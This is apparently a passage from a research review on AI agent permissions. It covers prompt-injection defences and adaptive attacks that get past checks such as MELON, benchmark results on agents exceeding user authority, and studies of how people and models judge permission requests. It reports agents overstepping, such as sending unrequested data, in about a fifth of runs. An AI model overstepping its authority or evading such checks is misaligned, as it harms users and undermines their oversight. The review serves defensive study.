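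Task Shield was weakest in the banking setting, where 6.25% of attacks succeeded on both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, compared with less than 1.5% in each of the other three settings. This may be because many banking attacks and many user requests both call for a payment, which makes it harder to tell them apart by whether they serve the task.

Zhu and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4o whether the text that the agent had retrieved contained malicious instructions. GPT-4o raised no false alarms on the harmless tasks, and attacks succeeded in only 1.3% of cases on average. However, it missed at least a fifth of the injections. The test ended a run as soon as GPT-4o reported an injection, so the agent could complete its task during an attack only if GPT-4o had missed the planted text, and it did so in 20.8% of runs. Attacks rarely succeeded because the agent ignored most of the injections that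 GPT-4o missed.

### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in these tests were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can try a text, see whether it works and revise it. He, Wang and colleagues compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026). They tested seven defences, including MELON but not Task Shield, on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each defence they recorded the most successful attack of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. The gap on Llama was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

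One weakness of the comparison is that He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, because adaptive attacks are expensive, ran those on only 40 cases that they describe as vulnerable. An attack would probably succeed more often on such cases even without adapting. However, the averages across all attacks suggest that this is not the main reason the adaptive attacks did better against MELON. Without any defence, 33.3% of the fixed attacks and 32.1% of the adaptive ones succeeded against Qwen3-4B. With MELON, the rates were 3.9% and 20.8%. If the choice of cases were responsible for the increase, the rate should also have risen without a defence.

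An attacker who can experiment may find wording that makes MELON's two runs differ, so that MELON raises no alarm. A low attack success rate on fixed attacks therefore shows only that a check can stop those attacks. The check may protect much less well against a determined attacker.

RETA, a system proposed by He and colleagues, trains an agent to reason, before each tool call, about whether the call follows from the user's request. One model learns to write attacks and is rewarded for those that succeed and those that use new strategies. The agent then trains on the successful attacks and is rewarded for ignoring the attacker's task, completing the user's task and giving a sound reason for its action.

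Adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA in 2.9% of cases on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama. The most effective method succeeded in 7.5% of cases on Qwen3-4B (three of 40). RETA completed almost as many harmless tasks as the undefended model (60.8% against 61.9% on Qwen3-4B), but during adaptive attacks it completed only 55.8% of the user's tasks on that model, fewer than the undefended agent or any of the seven other defences. MetaSecAlign, an earlier trained defence, let through 12.5% of the attacks but completed 69.2% of the tasks. The better choice depends on how much harm an attack can do.

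RETA is the best evidence in these tests that a model can keep to the user's request when an attacker adapts. However, it is limited to two small models, and like the other checks, it cannot recognise a thief's account number on an ordinary invoice.

He et al. also criticise Task Shield for not checking whether the next action follows from the user's task. This criticism seems mistaken, since Task Shield scores every tool call against the user's goals. Neither He et al. nor Jia et al. measured how well Task Shield withstands adaptive attacks.

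### Tests of current models without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody has tried to deceive it. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published AuthorizationBench, the source of the example of Emily's inbox. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised, and used them to build 286 tasks in ten areas, such as finance, travel and healthcare. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions that the instruction does not authorise. The test environment does not prevent these actions, but the agent can always complete the task without them.

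Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They ran each model with low and high reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, which supply the tools and instructions around the model. The overall overstepping rate was 19.2%, with rates ranging from 10.5% for one combination with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3.

Skill at the task did not prevent overstepping. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of their tasks, but their rates of overstepping differed widely. Overall, the rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). More reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. The framework also made a difference, as GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 18.9% of runs in Anthropic's framework but in about 14%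 in each of the other two.

Results also varied when an agent repeated a task. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and framework. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three runs.

Another comparison used 87 pairs of tasks that differed in what pushed the agent to overstep. One version of each task contained a malicious injection, and the other contained an ordinary pressure, such as a vague instruction, an instruction that no longer applied, or a shortcut that took fewer steps than the authorised method. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under injection, and the rate was higher under ordinary pressure for all four models. A check that looks only for attacks would miss the more common problem in these tasks.

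This does not show that attackers are the smaller danger, because the injections were fixed texts and the results for MELON suggest that attackers who could revise them would succeed more often. The size of the gap also depends on which ordinary pressures Zhang and colleagues included.

They write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. This holds only for tasks like theirs, which all contain some pressure to overstep. Such pressure may be much rarer in everyday tasks.

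Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents stay within their authority when no separate check is in place, so the 19.2% figure is not the error rate of a model acting as a judge. An agent may overstep because it misinterpreted the instruction, or because it carried out the task without checking whether it had the authority. A second model that only checks the action might detect what the agent missed.

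These results replace those for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as a guide to how well unprotected agents now behave. GPT-4o's attack success rate of 47.7% on AgentDojo, for example, is a poor predictor of how an agent that runs on GPT-5.6 Sol would behave. But Zhang and colleagues did not test Task Shield, MELON or Progent, so their results do not replace the older comparisons between those checks. The AgentPI results most likely to be out of date are those where a model missed a contradiction in its input, such as the false claim about the bank balance.

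### Why the figures on consulting the user show only an association

The agents in AuthorizationBench could contact the user at any time. They overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they did so before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the other runs. Zhang and colleagues rightly describe this as an association, because the agents chose whether to contact the user and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

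The agents decided when to ask, so the questions may not have caused the better behaviour. Agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limit of their authority was easy to see, and they might have respected that limit anyway. An agent that happened to be cautious in a particular run may also have been more likely both to ask and to behave well. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and area of the task, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in runs with a question, but they did not adjust for differences between individual tasks within an area. The bias could also go the other way. If agents asked mainly about difficult tasks, questions would look less useful than they are.

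Another problem is that many of the questions came too late to prevent overstepping. Agents asked the user a question in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped, but in 214 of these they asked only after first overstepping. If those 214 runs were moved to the group without a question, the rates of overstepping would be 4.9% with a question and 25.2% without. This comparison would be unfair in the opposite direction, because an agent that oversteps early has only a few steps in which to ask beforehand, while one that never oversteps can ask at any point in the run. The size of the difference therefore depends heavily on how one treats the timing, and none of these figures isolates the effect of asking.

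The "user" was also a language model with a script. It knew exactly what it was supposed to want and had a list of actions to refuse. It was always available, answered in a sentence or two, and never tired of questions. In the rule for when to ask, its chance of catching an unwanted action that the agent proposed was close to 1. Even if asking the user caused the whole difference, the result would show the value of consulting an almost perfect judge. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real people are needed, and note that their test leaves out slow replies and confirmation fatigue.

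An experiment could settle part of the question by giving the same agents the same tasks and randomly choosing the runs in which they may ask users questions. Measuring how much protection the answers give would still require real users.

### Judging a completed log

Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify each of the 6,864 runs by reading its log. A person who had not seen the model's answers then classified 100 of the logs. The two agreed on all 100 about whether the agent had completed the task, and on 97 about whether it had overstepped. VPI-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, similarly reports up to 98% agreement between a model's judgements and human labels.

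Claude Opus 5.5 had a much easier job than a check that has to decide before an action, so these figures do not show that models are already excellent judges of authority. The model received a list of actions that the user had not authorised, and only had to find out whether one of them had taken place. A program that must decide whether to allow a payment has no such list, and the main difficulty is working out what belongs on it.

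The completed log also contains information that is not available before a command runs. Claude Opus 5.5 could see the messages the agent had sent, the final contents of files, and the agent's account of what it had done. A check that runs before a command has to predict the command's effects and decide quickly. A false alarm at that point may also interrupt useful work, while a mistake in reviewing an old log does not.

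One of the three disagreements shows that the meaning of an instruction can be unclear even after the agent has acted. A user asked an AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The person judging the case considered the extra details unauthorised. Claude Opus 5.5 treated them as context, and they did not match the listed violation, which was sending the entire export of the user's records. Both knew what the AI agent had sent but disagreed about what "dates" covered.

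An agreement rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Since agents overstepped in 19.2% of all runs, a judge that never reported a violation would be right about 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues selected the 100 logs to cover both outcomes, so that figure is only approximate for their sample. They do not say how many of the three disagreements were missed violations and how many were false alarms. They also used only one human judge, so it is unknown how often two people would have disagreed.

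A late judgement can still be useful if someone can reverse the action. Emily, for example, could restore her archived threads once a model had found them in the log.

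## Experiments on how well people write policies and answer permission requests

The simulated user in AuthorizationBench could always identify which requests to refuse and was not subject to fatigue. Real people may click "allow" without reading the request, misunderstand what the agent is about to do, or understand it and still allow more than the task needs. These failures need different remedies, since clearer wording won't help people who don't read the request.

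Few researchers have studied people who supervise agents. In three experiments from 2026, a total of 209 participants answered permission requests under different designs. In a few other studies, people checked an agent's finished work or watched it browse. Much of the remaining evidence comes from older research on phones and web browsers.

### How many unwanted actions people catch

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 belonged to the tasks the user had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, including buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

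In one group, 34 participants had to allow or refuse every action. They refused 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the requested ones. In the rule for when to ask, these rates put *h*, the chance that the user catches an unwanted action, at about 0.6, and *f*, the chance that the user wrongly refuses a wanted one, at about 0.06. Both are worse than the illustrative values of 0.7 and 0.02.

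Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly nine in ten participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which the user hadn't requested but many travellers would welcome. Participants refused about 68% of the other unrequested actions. Other approvals are more worrying, because participants may have changed their minds in the agent's favour. Participants in a group that wrote rules in advance received 56 requests for unrequested actions that they had earlier said an agent should never take, and they approved 24.

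In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which would have broken a restriction the user had set. With an ordinary approval window, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the harmful requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones.

Both experiments may make people look more vigilant than they are in daily use. About four or five requests in ten were for unwanted actions, the sessions lasted 11 to 20 minutes, and participants had nothing else to do. A user who sees one unwanted request in a thousand while trying to work may well miss a larger share of them. But participants had no money or data of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful.

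### Requests that people don't read

In 2012, Android phones displayed an app's permissions just before the user installed it. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In each group, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study of 16 people who used agents, most of them daily. Only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and counts automatic approval as a factor in 80. Some users had switched off all permission requests because they would otherwise have faced hundreds in a session. These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely file a report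 when nothing goes wrong.

Approval fatigue is the more specific claim that the same person becomes less attentive after answering many requests. The best field data come from code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people over seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

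Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. Approval of agents' code rose more closely with the number of reviews a person had done than with the date, which is evidence against improving code. But approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. This is evidence against general tiredness, which should make reviewers more lenient with everyone. The reviewers may have learned, rightly or wrongly, to trust agents. Without a measure of how many bad submissions they approved, it is impossible to say whether their judgement got worse.

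In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they watched an agent more or less closely depending on the risk, their trust in it, the time they had and how tired they were.

Yan's experiment offers a limited test of whether people judge requests more carefully when they receive fewer. For a second group of 44 participants, Claude Sonnet 5 had reviewed the 18 actions in advance. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, a slightly smaller share than the group that judged all 18. Cutting the number of requests almost in half saved effort but did not improve judgement, even though most of the remaining requests should have been refused.

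Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone. Participants who judged every action spent about eight seconds on each. None of these researchers varied the number of requests over days or weeks and counted the errors. It is plausible that users of agents suffer approval fatigue and that fewer requests would cure it, but neither has been measured well.

### What people did with certificate warnings

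Supporters of the fatigue argument often point to the certificate warnings that web browsers show when they cannot confirm that a connection is secure. In their position paper, Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of these warnings without reading them. They cite *99% False Positives* (2022) by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, which reports what analysts in security operations centres think of their alarms, not how people respond to browser warnings.

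Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) measured how often users actually click through browser warnings, using data from more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70.2% of certificate warnings in Chrome but only about a third in Firefox. For malware and phishing warnings, the rates were about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. The 90% figure is therefore too high for every kind of warning measured, and far too high for most.

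The differences between warnings are more informative than any single rate, because people who had stopped reading warnings should ignore all of them about equally. Warning design is one likely reason for the gap between browsers, though the browsers also had different users. Clicking through a warning is also weak evidence that a user didn't read it, because many certificate warnings come from harmless faults in a site's settings, and a user who knows the site may be right to continue.

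Felt and colleagues later redesigned Chrome's warning and tested it in a field experiment, described in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). The share of all users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. Wang and colleagues base their point about simpler browser warnings on this work, but Felt and colleagues say they failed to make the warning easy to understand. They credit the improvement to "opinionated design", which uses visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice.

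This is good evidence that a safer default can protect people who don't understand a warning, but not that better wording improves understanding. A similar design would be harder to apply to agents. A browser can steer everyone away from a suspicious site, but most of an agent's requests are for actions the user wants, and steering people towards "refuse" would stop many of those too.

### Requests that people read but don't understand

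The 2012 Android survey also tested comprehension. Only 3% of online respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean, so paying attention to permissions would not have been enough for the rest to understand them fully.

Agents' requests can be even less clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Thirty-one of the 290 reports involved approval requests that showed a command but not its effects on the user's files.

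Hossain and colleagues tested whether a more informative window helps people judge permission requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Misled by a planted note, the agent copies the full invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, so a user can spot the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from. Four groups of 20 people judged requests with different windows.

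| What the window showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact call, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence on their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

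Participants also answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with the fullest window, compared with 57.1% with the plainest. This is the best evidence here that a better display reduces misunderstanding. However, the first row may exaggerate the problem, because the plain window did not show the restriction and real users would probably remember some of what they had told the agent.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Whether arranging them better also helped is uncertain. The adjusted rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower in the last row than in the row before it, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people using either of the last two windows approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

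The extra refusals can be weighed against the extra protection using the dollar values from the rule for when to ask. If one action in a hundred is unwanted, asking with the fullest window is worth about $2.60 more per action than not asking, and asking with the plainest window is worth about $1.30 more. The fullest window would still be ahead if the longer interruption cost twice as much.

People also tend not to notice when they have misunderstood something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests did not reveal. The instructions explained that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. They missed it in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence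 in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

More skilled programmers found more of these mistakes, but people with more experience of agents did not. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A visible failure may also have made participants more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in tasks that came straight after one with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, and checking code differs from approving an action. Still, the results suggest that users' confidence is a poor sign of whether they have checked properly.

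Hossain and colleagues describe an experiment from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) in which a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

People may give the wrong answer even when an agent asks about the right things. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people used websites designed to manipulate them, for instance by ticking a box in advance or hiding information. Each person did eight tasks alone and, for another eight, supervised OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, by watching recordings they could stop. According to the paper's table, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising Operator than when alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14.

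Some of the improvement was probably due to the agent. In separate tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Supervisors did worst in those five tasks, with success rates from 25% to 82%, compared with over 90% in each of the others. Only about 11 people supervised each task, so the individual rates are rough, but the agent seems to have referred the hardest decisions to people, who often got them wrong.

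### Allowing more than the task needs

A third group in Yan's experiment, with 35 participants, wrote rules before the agent's day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that judged every action. It was also 14.5 points lower than in the group with the automated reviewer, although that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

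Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules decided little in advance. When the agent asked about unrequested actions, participants approved 66.8% of the requests, compared with 40.3% in the group that judged everything. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 individually, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Both groups saw the same plain descriptions, so poor wording cannot easily explain the difference. Selection may explain part of it, since people who had chosen "never" for a type of request did not receive requests of that type. But 31 of the 35 rule-writers received the request to buy the lounge pass, and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had received it and refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the group that judged everything. Writing rules may have made people feel they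 had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data cannot show whether this is the reason, but participants felt about equally in control in all three groups.

Late in the study, Yan added participants only to the rule-writing group, so assignment was not fully random. The result was similar among the first 94 participants, who joined before this change.

A strict default would have prevented some of these approvals. Every action involving private information was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without harming the task. Participants could not have known this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" while two chose "allow". The "never" rules that participants did set blocked 31 unrequested actions and 11 that the task required. Stricter defaults can therefore reduce over-granting, but they also block useful work when categories are as broad as "spending money".

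Writing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. When Yan included the time spent writing the rules, the total was 128.8 seconds, compared with 142.1 seconds for judging every action, but the difference was not reliable. The saving would probably grow over a longer period because users write the rules only once.

Narrower choices may be a better remedy than stricter ones. *Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, a system that lets users extend a permission in small steps, for example from one file to its folder to the whole project. The 16 participants did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary buttons, where "Always Allow" covers everything a tool can do. They chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. ConLeash then allowed 41.9% of tool calls without asking again, and asked whenever the agent went beyond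 what the user had granted.

People evidently accept narrower permissions when a system offers them. However, the experiment did not measure whether the limits they chose were right for the task, and someone who clicks to dismiss a request may just as easily pick the broadest option. Wang, Li and Tian, who wrote the position paper, also helped develop ConLeash, so an independent test would be valuable.

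### Writing rules that do what the user means

For three further tasks, the participants in *Options, Not Clicks* typed a limit in ordinary language, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone else. A language model translated each sentence into formal rules, and ConLeash enforced them while a real agent worked. It handled 45 of the 48 sentences correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

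This is encouraging evidence about translation but weaker evidence about foresight, because the tasks were about setting a limit, whereas a user at home has to realise that a limit is necessary. Even a clear sentence can fail if the system has no way to express it. For example, ConLeash could not enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it could not tell the company's email addresses from others. In computer-generated tests, ConLeash blocked 86.4% of rule-breaking action sequences when the agent used one service and 73.9% when the agent used several.

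Yan found that a rule can also fail because a tool is misclassified. A language model sorted 120 tools into plain categories, such as deleting or spending, so that one rule could cover many tools. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A user who forbids deletion could therefore still lose a file to a tool that the model did not recognise as deleting files.

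Older research suggests that people struggle more when rules interact. In Windows XP, a person's access to a file depended on the rules for that person and for every group they belonged to. In *Improving User-Interface Dependability through Mitigation of Human Error* (2005), Maxion and Reeder found that people often set these permissions wrongly, and did much better with an interface that continuously displayed the resulting access. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), Wool found that professionals also make such mistakes. Serious errors were common in the 37 corporate firewalls he examined, especially in complicated sets of rules.

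None of the experiments with agents asked ordinary users to write detailed rules like those in Progent, so it is unknown how often users would overlook a rule, such as the one about unfamiliar accounts. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions a rule would cover before they choose it. Maxion and Reeder's results suggest this could help, but it has not been tried with agents.

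## Studies that put the same permission decisions to people and to models

The error rates given so far don't show whether people or models judge better, because the volunteers who approved harmful requests and the models that let attacks through on AgentDojo were judging different actions. A few researchers have given people and models the same decisions, mostly about access to personal data. Their results depend heavily on what they counted as a correct decision.

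### Phone permissions judged by 307 people and six models

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Huawei ran the largest of these studies, *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025). They asked smartphone users in Britain and the United States to imagine setting up an automatic permission assistant. Participants first wrote a privacy statement by answering four questions, such as which kinds of information they consider sensitive and whom they trust. This took half of them about eight minutes or less. Participants then decided whether well-known apps could use their calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. After discarding careless submissions and undecided answers, the researchers had 14,682 decisions from 307 people.

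The study used 111 different requests. For 84 of them, participants saw only the app's name and the permission. The other 27 came with a short scenario and screenshots.

| Type of request | Number | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 6 | WhatsApp asks for the camera when the user starts a video call | Allow |
| Unnecessary | 6 | Instagram asks for the camera when the user likes a post | Refuse |
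| Discretionary | 15 | Uber asks for the calendar so that it can suggest rides | None |

Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Mistral Medium 3, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3) first judged the same requests without any information about the participants. GPT-4o and Mistral then judged each participant's requests again, this time with that person's privacy statement.

People and models in this study read the same scenarios, which makes the comparison fair but removes much of the advantage users normally have from knowing more about their own situation. For example, someone paying a plumber may remember that they have a dispute with him over the work. Participants knew little that the models didn't, apart from their own preferences and habits. The models' task was also easier because the apps were reputable and none used prompt injection.

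### Three measures of a correct decision

Groschupp and colleagues consider the ideal decisions unobtainable, so they compare the models' decisions with three substitutes: what most participants chose, what the individual user chose, and the expected answer where there is one.

Without any privacy statement, the models matched the majority on 75% (DeepSeek) to 86% (GPT-4.1) of the requests. All six models allowed every essential request, as did the majority. GPT-5 refused all six unnecessary requests, as expected, but the majority refused only four, so GPT-5 matched the majority on just 67% of them. Grok refused only three but matched the majority on 83%, so it agreed with the majority more often than GPT-5 did while giving the expected answer less often.

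Matching individuals' choices is harder, because a model that knows nothing about the user has to give everyone the same answer. Only 4 of the 15 discretionary requests got the same answer from more than three-quarters of participants. GPT-4o matched the individual's choice in 66.5% of all decisions, and in 70.4% when it had the privacy statement. The statement raised Mistral's match rate from 67.4% to 69.9%. Participants refused 56% of all requests, which is the match rate a program would get by refusing everything.

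Even with the statements, GPT-4o refused about 43% of the requests that users had allowed and allowed about 19% of those they had refused. If the user's choice is treated as correct, GPT-4o wrongly blocked many more requests than the overall figure suggests.

The result reverses when decisions are scored against the expected answer. Participants refused only 55% of unnecessary requests, while GPT-4o, given their statements, refused 86.5%. The table shows the user's and the model's scores on each measure.

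| Measure | Decisions | User's score | GPT-4o's score, with the user's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's first choice | 981 on unnecessary requests | 100%, by definition | 55.3% |
| The expected answer | The same 981 | 55% | 86.5% |
| The user's opinion after reading GPT-4o's reason | 611 disagreements on all types of request | 42.1% | 48.6% |

In the first row, no model could beat the user, however good its judgement. In the second row, the user can be wrong, but what counts as wrong depends on the researchers' opinion of what an app needs. In one of the six unnecessary requests, WhatsApp reports that the phone's storage is full and asks for access to photos so that it can delete blurry ones. Groschupp and colleagues expected a refusal, but a user with a full phone might want to grant access.

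The participants' 55% may also reflect trust in well-known companies, as the researchers suggest. People might be more suspicious of an unfamiliar app. The decisions were hypothetical, so participants may have been more careless than usual, or more attentive because they had nothing else to do. Some also reported the permissions they had granted on their own phones. When they were shown those same permissions in the study without a scenario, they allowed 77% of them. People's role-play choices therefore resemble their real ones but are far from identical, which limits how well any model could match both.

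### What users thought after reading the model's reasons

While participants made their decisions, GPT-4o judged the same requests using the participants' privacy statements. Each participant then saw up to eight of GPT-4o's decisions, with a reason for each. In 611 cases, the participant and GPT-4o had made opposite decisions about whether to allow a request. Participants sided with GPT-4o in 48.6% of these cases, disagreed with it in 42.1% and were unsure in the rest.

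People were more likely to accept GPT-4o's decision when it was more cautious than their own. Of those who had simply allowed a request, 59.8% accepted GPT-4o's refusal, while only 27.3% of those who had refused a request accepted its decision to allow it.

This result suggests many first choices were hasty, but participants gave their opinion after reading an argument for GPT-4o's side and none for their own. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether GPT-4o was right or merely persuasive. Participants also judged the decision and the reason in a single question, so some may have been endorsing a sensible explanation rather than the decision itself.

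The paper combines the measures into an estimated success rate of 79% to 99%, depending on the type of request. A decision counts as a success if GPT-4o agreed with the user's first choice. If they disagreed, GPT-4o's decision receives credit according to how often the expected answer or users' later opinions supported it. This method is too generous because it counts a shared mistake as a success when the user and GPT-4o both allowed an unnecessary request. For unnecessary requests, the estimate based on expected answers is 93.5%, even though GPT-4o gave the expected answer only 86.5% of the time.

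### How much a privacy statement helps

The average gain from privacy statements was small, but results varied widely between participants. GPT-4o matched 38% to 90% of a participant's choices without the statements and 22% to 100% with them. Across GPT-4o and Mistral, the match for a single participant rose by as much as 55 percentage points or fell by as much as 33.

The researchers examined the ten people who gained most and the ten who lost most. Those who gained tended to have strong views and act on them, like one who wrote that he granted whatever an app requested. Among those who lost, some contradicted their own statements and others wrote balanced statements that gave little guidance. Longer statements helped slightly, and it made little difference whether participants filled in a form or talked to a chatbot.

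A user's statement about privacy can also make a model less safe. The share of decisions in which Mistral allowed an unnecessary request that the user had refused rose from 4.4% without the statements to 8.8% with them. People who describe themselves as relaxed about privacy may still object to a particular request.

Groschupp and colleagues also added eight of each user's earlier decisions to GPT-4o's instructions. GPT-4o became more cautious, but it agreed with the user's other decisions about one percentage point less often.

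Another option is for the model to decide only when it is confident and leave the rest to the user. With one pair of cutoffs, GPT-4o settled 64% of the decisions and never allowed a request that the user had refused. However, a program that refused everything would also never allow an unwanted request, and in 30% of the decisions GPT-4o settled, it refused something the user had allowed. The researchers chose and tested the cutoffs on the same data, so the cutoffs may work less well for other users. GPT-4o's confidence tended to be higher when more participants agreed with its decision, but GPT-4.1's did not, so a company could not simply reuse the cutoffs with a new model.

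### Predicting which data people will share with an agent

Researchers tried to predict Android users' permission choices long before language models could do so. Groschupp and colleagues describe assistants by Liu and colleagues, from 2014 and 2016, that recommended settings based on user profiles, and a 2018 study in which Wijesekera and colleagues improved predictions by including the context of a request. These systems usually needed a user's past decisions, special training and a fixed list of features, which would not cover the new kinds of data that agents constantly encounter.

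Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), including several of IsolateGPT's developers, addressed this difficulty in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* with a predictor built around a language model. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with various tools. For each piece of data, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for that occasion only.

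The predictor combines two methods. OpenAI's o3-mini receives the user's earlier decisions, age group, education, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. A second program finds users with similar histories and suggests what this user would choose. The combination predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, only slightly more than o3-mini (84.4%) or the second program (83.3%) alone.

The predictor's 85.1% accuracy is less impressive beside a simple baseline. Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 5,244 were permissions to share, so a program that always shared would have been right 69% of the time. That program would have overridden every refusal, however, while the predictor overrode 15.2% of refusals and withheld 14.8% of the data that users wanted to share.

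The test also excluded answers that applied to one occasion only, which were more than half of the total. Participants who gave these answers had asked the assistant to check with them next time, and may have felt that their decision would depend on the circumstances. The predictor's accuracy is therefore known only for decisions that people were willing to settle permanently.

The predictor was much more accurate when it had a user's own history. Without it, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than a program that always shared. Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised this to 77.7%. This seems to conflict with the ETH Zurich result, in which eight earlier decisions did not help. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues used only settled preferences and often had more of them for each user.

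The predictor's errors were concentrated among certain users and kinds of data. It was right 97.6% of the time for the fifth of users it served best and 69.7% for the fifth it served worst. It was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where it withheld 87.5% of what users were willing to share. An agent that pays bills would need this kind of data. The predictor's accuracy rose to 94.4% on the requests where it was most confident, but these were only about a quarter of the total.

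Even a predictor that matched users' decisions perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. Participants shared data 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the task needed it, and 38% of the time even when they recognised that it was unnecessary. Wu and colleagues seem to have tested the predictor only on data that the tasks did need, so its accuracy probably doesn't show how it would handle a tool that requests more data than it needs.

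### Results with newer models

The ETH Zurich study includes no model newer than GPT-5, and Wu and colleagues used only o3-mini. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to predict how 1,000 people in five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues, had answered questions about sharing data.

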